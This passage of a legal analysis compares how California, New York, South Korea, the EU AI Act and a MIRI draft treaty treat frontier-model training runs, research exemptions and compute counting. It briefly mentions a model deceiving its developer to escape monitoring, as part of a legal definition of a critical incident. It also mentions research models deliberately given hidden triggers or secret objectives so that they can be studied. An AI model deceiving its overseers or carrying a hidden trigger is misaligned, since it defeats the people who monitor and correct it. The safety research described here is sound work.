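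The bill's supporters replied that universities were not spending $100 million on a training run, and that the final text required developers to shut down only the copies they controlled. That largely answers the fear that the bill would regulate professors directly. It does much less to address the indirect effect, and an academic exemption wouldn't have helped with that either, because the duties that worried Li fell on the companies supplying the models.

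Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, when smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. A research exemption would not have addressed that objection.

### California's SB 53

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its computation threshold is similar to the one in SB 1047, but its duties are much lighter. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 leaves out many of the earlier bill's stricter requirements, including those that applied before training.

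Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a person becomes a frontier developer once they have "initiated the training of" a frontier model, if they have used or intend to use more than 10^26 operations to train it. A developer that starts a training run planned to use 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore covered on the first day, when it has done almost none of the computation.

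The definition of a frontier model refers to one that "was trained" above the threshold, so a developer could argue that it has no frontier model until training crosses that line. This reading is weak because it would leave the words "initiated" and "intends to use" with almost no effect, and because courts must interpret the law liberally in favour of its purposes. No reported ruling seems to have tested the argument.

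A model can fall outside the law because of its characteristics, but not because of its purpose. A frontier model must be trained on broad data, produce general output and be adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A huge model that only predicts the weather would probably fail that test, whether it was built for research or by an insurance company for profit.

#### Later fine-tuning

The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material change that the developer makes. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations on its first run and a research team later adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which crosses the threshold. The second stage would count even if the company treated it as a separate research project.

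The law is less clear about a university that fine-tunes somebody else's model. Suppose a company releases a model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train, and a university uses another 10^22 to study how the model handles medical questions. The finished model is above the threshold. But the definition of a developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the university used less than a ten-thousandth of the total. The better reading is that the university is not a frontier developer. Otherwise, thousands of students who adapt large open models would have to file reports with the state.

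#### Access for evaluation

One of the law's duties, publishing a transparency report, applies only when a developer deploys a model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model does not count as deploying it.

This provision protects research on a model but not research that uses the model as a tool. A company can let 40 outside biologists test whether its unreleased model gives dangerous advice about viruses, and this doesn't count as deployment. If it gives them the model to help with their own studies of viruses, it has deployed the model, because evaluation is no longer the primary purpose. The word "primary" allows some incidental use. A biologist who keeps a useful answer from the test for her own paper would be unlikely to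 turn the test into a deployment. That would be much harder to argue under the AI Act's "sole purpose" wording.

#### The revenue line

The law has two levels of duty. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it deploys a model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and respect whistleblowers' rights. A critical incident usually involves actual death, injury or catastrophic harm, but the term also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. All of these duties except the deployment report can apply before release.

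Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal use as well as release. Only they face the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A non-profit laboratory with annual revenue of $40 million could cross the computation threshold and have to meet the basic duties, but the Attorney General could not seek those penalties if it failed to do so.

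An earlier version of the bill set a lower revenue threshold of $100 million. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the increase among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. The higher threshold excludes most start-ups and independent research institutes, though it is not a specific exemption for research.

The revenue threshold may not exempt large research universities. The law does not restrict "gross revenues" to sales of AI or to commercial income, and if tuition, grants and hospital fees count, many research universities are well above the threshold. Stanford, for example, takes in several billion dollars a year. Universities fall outside the law mainly because a training run of 10^26 FLOP is too expensive for them, and that cost is falling. It is also unclear whether the law covers public universities such as the University of California, because it applies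 to a "person" without saying whether that includes a state body.

SB 53 supports academic research by creating a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research that would be based at the University of California if possible. The plan depends on state funding. The law would not exempt a private university that rented enough of the cluster to train a frontier model.

From 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, taking into account whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this. The legislature has to make any change itself. According to the committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation.

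### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law has had two quite different versions. The first passed in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it that December. AGORA's database of AI laws reproduces that version in *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Its replacement, Senate Bill 8828, became law on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

#### The 2025 version

The original text covered a "large developer", meaning a person that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. Most duties had to be met before deployment. Deploying a model included simply using it, but not training, developing or evaluating it, so a pure experiment was already largely outside the law. The cost calculation also counted only the final training run of each model, so spending on exploratory runs did not bring a developer closer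 to the threshold.

The 2025 text already exempted academic research at accredited universities. Its next sentence said that if a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, the recipient became the large developer. A university could train a frontier model under the exemption and sell it outright, but the buyer would take on the law's duties. The law firm Baker McKenzie presents the transfer rule as a qualification of the academic exemption in *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*.

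If the university kept some rights and licensed the model to a drug company, the rule did not make the company a large developer. The university might have become one, since licensing a model for money is hard to describe as academic research. But the university could have argued that the training was academic even though the licensing wasn't, and the text did not explain how to separate the two.

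#### What the 2026 amendments kept

The New York State Assembly's replacement bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes its definitions almost word for word from California's law, including the early trigger and the revenue threshold. It drops the cost test and the rules on distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

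The amendments reduced the burden on developers in several ways, but they now cover a developer once it begins training a model rather than once it has trained one. This makes the academic exemption more important. Columbia and Cornell each take in billions of dollars a year, so without the exemption either could become a large frontier developer on the first day of a big enough training run.

The exemption remains, and according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), it now also covers the Empire AI Consortium and Institute, through which New York universities share a computing centre. Of the state's academic bodies, this one is the most likely to reach 10^26 FLOP.

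The exemption covers only accredited institutions in New York, while the law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part" in the state. A Massachusetts university with a few engineers in Manhattan might therefore be subject to the law but unable to use the exemption. The Act also does not define academic research. A professor training a model with company money, under a contract that gives the company the first right to use it, could reasonably argue either that the work is academic research or that it is not.

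Public universities may fall outside the Act for a different reason. The Act defines a "person" through a list of businesses and associations that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". One can read this to mean that everything on the list is non-governmental, so the Act would not cover the State University of New York even when its work is not academic research. No court has considered this reading.

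The definition of a large developer no longer includes the sentence about transfers. Under the new definitions alone, a company that bought a finished model from an exempt university could argue that it had never trained a frontier model or begun to train one. The duties would apply if the company used more than 10^26 operations of its own on the model, but they might not apply if it only put its name on the model and sold access.

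Other states may set different thresholds and exemptions. Illinois took up the subject in 2026 with SB 315, and New York's exemption would not shield a university in Chicago from an Illinois law. If a legislature copied California's definition of a developer without adding an academic exemption, its law would cover private universities from the first day of training.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

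South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to systems trained with a total of at least 10^26 FLOP, a threshold set by presidential decree. The decree adds other conditions, including that the system uses the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The computation threshold is in effect a first filter, much as Heim and Koessler recommend.

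The operator of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks "throughout the AI lifecycle", run a system for handling accidents, and report the results to the science ministry. These duties seem to cover development as well. But they apply only to AI business operators, meaning those who develop AI and provide it to others, or who use it to offer products or services. It is not obvious that this includes an organisation that trains a model, studies it and deletes it.

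Korea's Act has no general research exemption, although it excludes systems used only for national defence or security. A university that only publishes papers about its model is probably not an AI business operator, but one that sells hospitals access to the model could be, because the definition covers organisations as well as companies. The Korean rule is thus closer to the EU's approach than to California's. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year, so there is little enforcement yet to show how it interprets the definition.

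### A treaty that would cap training

All these laws allow a developer to do a large training run if it meets certain duties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk, published a draft international agreement in November 2025 that would forbid most such runs. Countries that joined would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and supervise runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They would also track AI chips so that inspectors could check for secret training.

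The cap depends on the size of the training run, so labelling the run research would not lift it. The cap would be 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's price. That is well within the means of a university department, whereas the state laws begin at about a hundred times that cost.

The draft would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, even if that research uses little computation. MIRI argues that a cap on computation works only as long as dangerous models need a lot of it. If researchers keep publishing more efficient training methods, somebody will eventually be able to build a dangerous model under the cap. A regulator could keep lowering the cap, but the published methods would remain available.

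That logic is sound, and it applies to every threshold discussed here, although some erosion does less harm to a reporting law than to a ban. The prohibition on research is still the hardest part of the draft to defend. Inspectors can count chips, but a better algorithm may be a few pages of mathematics, and its author may not know in advance whether it will make large models cheaper or only speed up a hearing aid. A ban on publishing such work would also face serious constitutional objections in the United States, where courts protect scientific speech.

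The cap itself would affect valuable science. Evo 2 used 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the limit, so biologists would need special permission to train a model like it. Another objection is that governments are unlikely to agree to the draft, and would suspect each other of cheating if they did. MIRI concedes that the political will does not exist now. Its case rests on the view that superintelligence could kill everyone. Readers who share that view would consider the loss of some useful models a minor harm, while those who think the danger remote would conclude that the draft does great harm to science for little benefit.

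### The laws compared

| Measure | Does a duty begin before release? | Does purpose matter? | Who escapes? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 proposed rule | Yes, when a developer plans a run | No | No group by name; the rule would have included universities | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| SB 1047, California | Yes, before training begins | Slightly: use beyond training and evaluation added duties | Developers whose runs cost $100 million or less | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
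| SB 53, California | Yes, once training begins | Only for access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model | Developers with revenue of $500 million or less escape the heavier duties and civil penalties | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2026 version | Yes, once training begins | Yes, for universities | Accredited universities in the state, for academic research; Empire AI; the same revenue line as California for heavier duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
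| AI Basic Act, South Korea | Probably, but only for businesses that provide AI | Only indirectly | Those who do not provide AI; defence and security systems | In force, with a grace period for fines |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Yes, as a ban | Not for the cap | No one automatically | Proposal |

### One training run under each law

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue plans to train a general language model using 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It has engineers in California and New York, calls the run research and does not intend to release the model.

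Under the Commerce Department's proposed rule, the company would have had to notify the government up to six months ahead. SB 1047 would also have applied, because the run would have cost about $140 million at Heim and Koessler's estimate of computing costs. The company would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut down the model before training started. If computing had cost less than half that estimate per operation by then, the run would have cost under $100 million and the bill would not have applied.

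SB 53 applies to the company from the first day. The company must publish a safety framework and report any critical incident, but it does not have to publish a transparency report while outsiders have access only to help develop or evaluate the model. From 1 January 2027, the RAISE Act will impose similar duties because part of the development takes place in New York. South Korea's Act probably does not apply while nobody outside the company uses the model. MIRI's treaty would prohibit the run, which is 200 times the cap. Labelling the run "research" does not change any of these outcomes.

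Suppose a private university with $3 billion in revenue carries out the same run for an academic study of how language models learn. The Commerce Department's rule would have covered it too, because its definition of a company expressly included academic institutions. SB 1047 would also have treated the university like the company. If the university is in California, SB 53 makes it a frontier developer on the first day, and a large one if its tuition, grants and other income count as gross revenue.

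The RAISE Act exempts an accredited university in New York that does all the work there, for as long as the study remains academic research. The exemption would not cover letting a drug company use the model for a fee. South Korea's Act would probably not apply to the study. The treaty would forbid the training run, just as it would for a company.

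## What computation counts towards the EU thresholds

The EU's computation thresholds are lower than the American ones, and its rules for adding up computation are more detailed. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose from about 10^23 FLOP. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to match the capabilities of the most advanced models and so to pose systemic risk. A developer that divides its work into several projects and calls some of them research can cross the higher threshold even if no single training run reaches it.

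### Two thresholds and a two-week deadline

The figure of 10^23 FLOP comes from the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, not from the Act, and it is only indicative. In one of the Commission's examples, a speech-transcription model that took 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose, because transcription is the only task it does well. A model below the figure can still qualify as general-purpose if it handles a wide range of tasks. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

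If a model's training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP, its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The notice includes the amount of computation, to two significant figures, and the provider's estimation method. If the estimate before the main training run is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring the total computation for the rest of the model's life.

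The Commission issued its guidelines on this subject on 18 July 2025. A Mayer Brown update of 30 July 2026, carried by Mondaq, dates guidelines on this subject to 18 July 2026, but the year is probably a mistake, as no revised version seems to have appeared.

### Notice during training

Article 52 can require a company to give notice while a model is still training. But Article 3(63) excludes models in development from the definition of a general-purpose model, and a model halfway through training is plainly in development. On a literal reading, the company has nothing to notify.

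IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, takes the narrow view that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. The definition of a provider and the general exclusion of work before release in Article 2(8) both support this view. But Recital 112 explains that companies can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold, which would have little point if no duty could arise before release. Defenders of the narrow view could reply that the Act's words "will be met" still apply to a released model that continues to train, but this fits poorly with the recital's emphasis on planning and reserving chips. Article 55 also counts against the narrow view, because it requires providers to deal with systemic risks that come from a model's development.

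The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu takes the wide view that the duties apply from the start of pre-training, the long first run that gives a model its general abilities. But it applies this only once a model qualifies as general-purpose, so it does not settle whether an unreleased research model does.

The Commission has taken a position between the two. Its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A that predates the guidelines, says that the Act excludes work before release "as a general matter". But it then lists duties that apply to the development of models "intended for, but prior to, the placing on the market", including notification, documentation and risk assessment. The guidelines take the same approach to the start of the rules in August 2025. The Commission expects notice from companies that had trained, were training or were planning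 to train a systemic-risk model "with a view to placing the model on the market".

The Commission therefore seems to treat intention to release as decisive. This reading gives both articles an effect and is the best available guide to enforcement. However, it has no clear basis in the wording of Article 3(63), which does not mention intention. It also makes the deadline depend on plans that only the company knows. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP purely for study and decides five months later to sell access. The two weeks would presumably run from the decision to sell, but the guidelines do not cover this case. Customer contracts or a launch budget could show that the company decided earlier than it claims.

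The Commission had promised to clarify how the Act applies to models in development. The guidelines quote the exclusion in Article 3(63) when they define a general-purpose model, but that passage does not explain how the exclusion fits with the requirement to give notice during training. According to Lexis+, a legal information service, companies' doubts include whether the Act is relevant during development and how far the research exemption extends.

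### What goes into the total

Under the guidelines, a developer counts only the operations that directly update the model's parameters towards the 10^23 threshold. The 10^25 threshold applies to cumulative computation, meaning all computation that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. This includes computation used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by a model).

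| Computation | Does it count towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and other later training | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes, including samples the developer throws away |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training models whose weights the developer merges or reuses | Yes |
| Evaluation and red-teaming | No |
| Exploratory experiments that only teach the engineers something | No |
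| Failed experiments in making synthetic data, with the results discarded | No |
| Training the larger model from which a smaller one learns (distillation) | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |

The exclusion for exploratory experiments is the closest thing to a research exemption in the counting rules, but it depends on how an experiment affects the final model. If a company trains 200 small models to find the best settings and then deletes them, none of that computation counts, because only the engineers' knowledge carries over. But if the company starts the large model from one small model's weights, it must count the computation used to train that small model.

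Computation spent on discarded data is harder to classify. If a model writes 100 sample answers and the developer trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts under the guidelines, because the developer needed all of them to find the best. If an entire data experiment fails and the developer throws away the results, none of its computation counts. The Commission's explanation suggests that a developer that keeps 1 per cent of a batch could not exclude the rest by calling it a separate failed experiment, since the rejected answers were also part of the selection.

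The exclusion of public synthetic data is open to abuse. As the guidelines are worded, a company could avoid counting the computation used to generate its own data by posting the data online before training. The Commission justifies the exclusion on the grounds that developers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other material on the internet, but a company that generated the data knows where it came from. Recital 111 includes synthetic data generation in the total without distinguishing private from public data, so the Commission would have grounds to object.

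A developer can reach its estimate from the model's design, using the 6ND formula, or from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

In this formula, N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed the chips achieve. The guidelines apply it to an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours. With a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and 50 per cent use, the result is about 10^23 FLOP.

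The Commission accepts an estimate that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A company near a threshold could therefore report 9 × 10^24 in good faith when the true total was 1.1 × 10^25. It must record its assumptions, so an authority could later ask why it chose the lower figure.

A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, after any small experiments. Anything the provider later does to the model, or has others do on its behalf, counts as work on the same model, both before and after release. A new project name or version number does not reset the compute total.

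### Adding up a divided run

Suppose a company pre-trains a language model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and describes the run as research into how models learn. Five months later, it decides to improve the model's scientific reasoning. It uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to have the model write practice problems and solutions, which it keeps private, and 3 × 10^24 FLOP to continue training the model on this data and other material. It also uses 10^24 FLOP on trial runs that it deletes and 5 × 10^23 FLOP on red-teaming.

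The trial runs and red-teaming do not count. The rest adds up as follows:

(6 + 2 + 3) × 10^24 = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The model is above the threshold, although the largest single run used only 60 per cent of the threshold amount. The two training stages total 9 × 10^24 operations, so the model exceeds the threshold only because the computation used to generate data also counts. The first run counts even if it is called research, because it gave the model its general abilities and the company built on the result.

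If the company intended from the start to release the model and had planned all three stages, it had to notify the Commission within two weeks of that first estimate. If it decided on the later stages only in the fifth month, the two weeks began then, before the continued training had started. If it still has no plan to release the model, the Commission apparently thinks the company does not yet have to notify. But all 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, including the research run, would still count if the company later decided to sell access.

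### When somebody else continues the training

The company might instead publish the model after the first run and leave the later stages to others. The guidelines treat an independent party that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. A third of 6 × 10^24 FLOP is 2 × 10^24, so an unrelated firm that adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training becomes a provider. Its documentation, copyright and data-summary duties cover only the modification.

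That firm would probably also owe the systemic-risk duties. Under the annex to the guidelines, developers who start from existing weights should include the computation used to produce those weights. If the firm also generated the practice problems, its total would be the same 1.1 × 10^25.

Hiring a university to do the continued training would not help the company either, because work done on its behalf counts as its own. The Commission decides case by case whether the party modifying a model is independent, and treats control of the weights as an important factor.

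A chain of smaller modifications is more likely to escape the thresholds. If three unrelated laboratories each add 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP to the published model in turn, the final version will have used 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP in total. Each laboratory has used less than a third of the original model's computation, and the first company is not responsible for what they do to its model. The Commission could still find that one of the changes was significant, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

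A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original model's total training compute uses a default threshold, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not. If a modification to a systemic-risk model passes the one-third test, the modified model is automatically classed as having systemic risk too. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) says the test also applies to models released before August 2025. The original providers of those models have until August 2027 to comply, but a third party that makes a large enough change must follow the rules for new models.

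A relative test has odd results for very large models. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a third of that is almost 1.3 × 10^25. Another company could therefore modify the model using 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP without becoming a provider under this test, although a new model trained with that much computation would be presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission chose a relative test because retraining a large model on a given amount of data takes more computation than retraining a small one. It concedes that few current modifications meet the test and calls the test mainly forward-looking. Most academic fine-tuning clearly falls below the threshold, because a project of 10^22 FLOP uses far less than a third of the computation used to train any frontier model.

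### Does training computation still track capability?

The presumption at 10^25 FLOP is based on the assumption that more training computation generally produces a more capable model, but better training methods weaken that link. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. If that rate has held in the 26 months since the Act entered into force, a developer could now match a 10^25 FLOP model of August 2024 with about 10^24 FLOP. The plausible range gives about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The estimate is based on models from before 2024, so extending it to 2026 is uncertain.

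DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. The total training computation for the two models was still far below the EU threshold.

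The threshold also becomes too broad as more models pass it. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and they cannot all be among the most advanced in the world. A fixed threshold can therefore miss an efficient new model while still covering an older one that many competitors have overtaken.

#### Distillation

DeepSeek used distillation to improve several small open models, training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 55.5 per cent of the problems on a 2024 American mathematics competition, against 9.3 per cent for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Even if each example had been 10,000 tokens long, training the 7-billion-parameter model on all of them once would have taken only about 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP.

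The annex does not count the computation used to train the larger model, only the usually tiny amount used to generate the examples, and only if they stay private. A company could therefore train a very large model, call it an internal research project, and release only a small model that had learned from it. The small model's total would include almost none of the computation behind its abilities.

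The annex excludes the larger model's training even when the two models count as the same model. They can count as the same because the guidelines define a model broadly. The guidelines treat a provider's later work as part of the same model, and they mention distillation as a reason why one model is hard to separate from the next. The Commission could close the gap by revising its list of exclusions, which it expects may change as technology evolves.

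#### Reinforcement learning

The guidelines count the computation used to update a model's parameters during reinforcement learning. The computation used to generate the model's attempts at problems should also count, because those attempts contribute to the model's capabilities and because they resemble privately generated data. Computation used to train a separate model to score the attempts does not count, however large that model is.

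Reinforcement learning once added little to the computation used to train a model. DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 chip-hours to turn its V3 model into R1, roughly 5 per cent of the 2.8 million it had needed for V3. By July 2025, xAI was saying that the reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model had reached the scale of pre-training.

The counting rules can handle this growth, but it makes the estimate before pre-training less reliable. A company that plans to use 6 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training may not decide until months later whether to use another 10^24 or 6 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The duty to keep monitoring the total therefore matters more than it did when pre-training accounted for nearly all the computation.

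#### Computation at use

A model can also perform better if it uses more computation to answer each question. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on the ARC-AGI-1 reasoning test, and 87.5 per cent when it used about 172 times as much computation for its answers. The extra computation would not count towards the EU threshold, because it did not change the model's parameters.

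Computation used to run a model counts only if the results are then used in training. For example, a laboratory that runs a model overnight to search for new materials must add that computation to the model's training total only if it then trains the model on the private record of the search.

### Designation, rebuttal and amendment

The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria include the model's evaluation results, its number of users and its access to tools. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the panel has 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting.

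Designation is the obvious way to cover an efficient or distilled model that falls below the compute threshold, but there is little evidence on which to designate an unreleased research model. Its developer could also argue that Article 3(63) excludes it from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. A provider whose model is designated must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

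A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue in its notification that the model does not match the most advanced ones. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Because the test concerns capabilities, the argument is plausible for an ambitious experiment that produced a mediocre model, but not for a very capable model that its developer merely describes as experimental. The Commission treats safety measures as a way of managing the risk rather than as grounds for rebuttal, so a strong model with a good filter keeps its classification.

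If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially, for example if further training makes the model much better. If a provider never notifies, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider. The duties then apply retroactively from when the model first met the condition.

The Commission can also change the threshold or add benchmarks through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers in the Act. Whether the threshold should rise or fall is unclear. The Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the threshold as those models improve. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon does not become less dangerous because more capable models exist, and better training methods keep reducing the computation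 needed to build one. Lowering the threshold would cover more such models, but it would also bring more universities under the rules.

### Computation as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's defence of computation as a first filter still holds against much of this evidence, because they never claimed that it measures danger accurately, and a developer can still calculate the figure in advance. The companies that have to count are also well placed to do it. The Commission estimates in its questions and answers that reaching 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros, and anyone spending that much already tracks its chips closely.

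The defence is weaker for models that learn most of their skills from a larger model or gain them through extra computation when used. A low computation total is poor evidence that these models are low risk. Counting some of the larger model's training computation would partly fix this, but developers would then have to divide that computation among all the models that learned from it. Testing capabilities before release is simpler, and the Commission could require it through its power to add benchmarks.

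Whether authorities can check the figure depends on who holds the records. Chip-hours and cloud bills provide evidence of the computation used, and the hardware formula needs only four numbers. Finding a run that nobody has declared is much harder. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats verifying both declared and undeclared runs as a challenge.

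The Commission has had full enforcement powers over model providers only since 2 August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office prefers technical talks with companies and expects to use its formal powers when talks fail. On 29 August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information, some about safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

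Such requests go to providers of general-purpose models. A developer that regards its unreleased model as research could reply that it is not a provider, and the Commission would have to settle that objection before it could check the total computation. On the narrow reading of Article 3(63), the EU would therefore lose the main advantage of measuring computation, which is being able to identify a large model before anyone has used it.

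## What counts as scientific research, and whether publishing a model ends the exemption

The AI Act does not define scientific research. This matters little before a model is placed on the market or put into service, because Article 2(8) excludes all development work. It matters more once people regularly use or share the model, because the Article 2(6) exemption covers only scientific research. Lawyers have looked to chemicals law and data protection law for ways to identify such research.

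Three projects show how far the borrowed tests differ. In an interpretability study, researchers at an AI company train a small language model and trace which of its internal parts produce which behaviour. They choose their own questions and publish what they find. In an efficiency project, engineers at the same company build a system that schedules training runs so that chips sit idle less. The company will use the system to train its next commercial model and keeps the method secret. In a partnership, a university faculty and a start-up study bias in generative models. Their project has ethical review and a commitment to publish, and the start-up may use the results in its products.

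### Scale and purpose, by analogy with chemicals

Pistillo starts from Recital 25, which contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research. REACH, the EU chemicals regulation, makes a similar distinction, so he takes two criteria from it. Scientific research happens at laboratory scale under controlled conditions, and it does not aim at a product. Product-oriented research would include any work meant to improve or scale up a model's capabilities, a company's AI products or the process that trains them.

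Pistillo's main examples of science are interpretability and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault in order to study it. One team built a hidden trigger into a model and tested whether safety training removed the behaviour. Another gave a model a secret objective and then audited it. He also mentions a simulated fruit fly that Google DeepMind made with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute to learn how brain, body and environment drive an animal's behaviour. He classes better use of chips, and reinforcement learning that patches weaknesses in current systems, as product work.

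The interpretability study therefore passes. It closely resembles work at OpenAI that Pistillo cites, in which researchers trained a model similar to the long-outdated GPT-2 and forced most of its weights to zero to make its computations easier to separate. The efficiency project fails because Pistillo gives saving chip time as an example of product work. The partnership is small enough to pass on scale, but its purpose is harder to determine. It looks like science if the partners are searching for general facts about bias rather than a way to repair the start-up's model.

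Pistillo has doubts about both parameters, scale and purpose. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, and the collaboration that announced the Higgs boson there had around 3,000 authors. Future AI systems might support projects of that size, and a limit based on laboratory scale would wrongly exclude them from the exemption. Purpose is unstable because research done with no product in view can later be used in one. A researcher might work out a new way for models to learn, and the company might then build its next generation of models on it. The interpretability study could also be used in a product if engineers learned from it which parts of a model they can safely remove.

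Another weakness of the analogy is that REACH sets a limit of one tonne a year, and nobody has proposed an equivalent number of FLOP for scientific AI research. The European Chemicals Agency's guidance, as Pistillo quotes it, also counts routine quality control at laboratory scale as scientific research, although that is ordinary commercial work. Chemicals law thus supports his parameter of scale better than his parameter of purpose, which decides most AI cases. He calls REACH only an initial point of reference.

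### Six factors from data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) relaxes some of its rules for scientific research. Researchers may keep personal data for longer, for example, and may reuse data that somebody collected for another purpose without first testing whether the two purposes are compatible. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, has now proposed a way to tell which projects qualify. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) set out six factors, which would apply to the three projects roughly as follows:

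| Factor | Interpretability study | Efficiency project | Partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodical and systematic approach | Yes | Yes, if the engineers follow a plan | Yes |
| Adherence to the field's ethical standards | Yes, if the team can show it | Unclear | Yes, through ethical review |
| Verifiable results, open to criticism and shared | Yes | No, because the method stays secret | Yes |
| Independent, qualified researchers | Yes, if managers leave the team free to choose questions and publish | Doubtful, because the company sets the goal | Yes |
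| Aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing | Yes | No | Yes, despite the start-up's commercial interest |
| Potential to add to science or apply it in a new way | Yes | Possibly | Yes |

If a project meets all six factors, the EDPB presumes that it is scientific research. If it misses any, whoever controls the data must justify calling it scientific research, and that claim is more plausible the more factors the project meets. The research team can work for a company, provided it is qualified and free from undue pressure.

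The partnership closely resembles an EDPB example in which a start-up and a university faculty win a grant to study bias in generative AI, submit to the university's ethics board and publish a peer-reviewed paper. The EDPB concludes that this is scientific research, even though the start-up may exploit the findings. It reaches the opposite conclusion about a retailer that analyses its customers' purchases to improve its marketing, does not share the results and has its marketing staff do the work.

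The efficiency project is closer to the retailer's case. Secrecy alone would not exclude it, because the EDPB accepts that trade secrets can limit what researchers share. But the engineers also have no aim beyond reducing their employer's costs, which weakens their claim to be doing scientific research. Legal 500's *The Concept Of Scientific Research In Data Protection Law* (2026) suggests that a documented project testing a new training method, with ethical safeguards, independent judgement and verifiable results, would have a stronger claim than routine optimisation. The engineers could therefore improve their position by studying scheduling in general and publishing the method. That would help less under Pistillo's approach, which treats better use of chips as product work even if the method is published.

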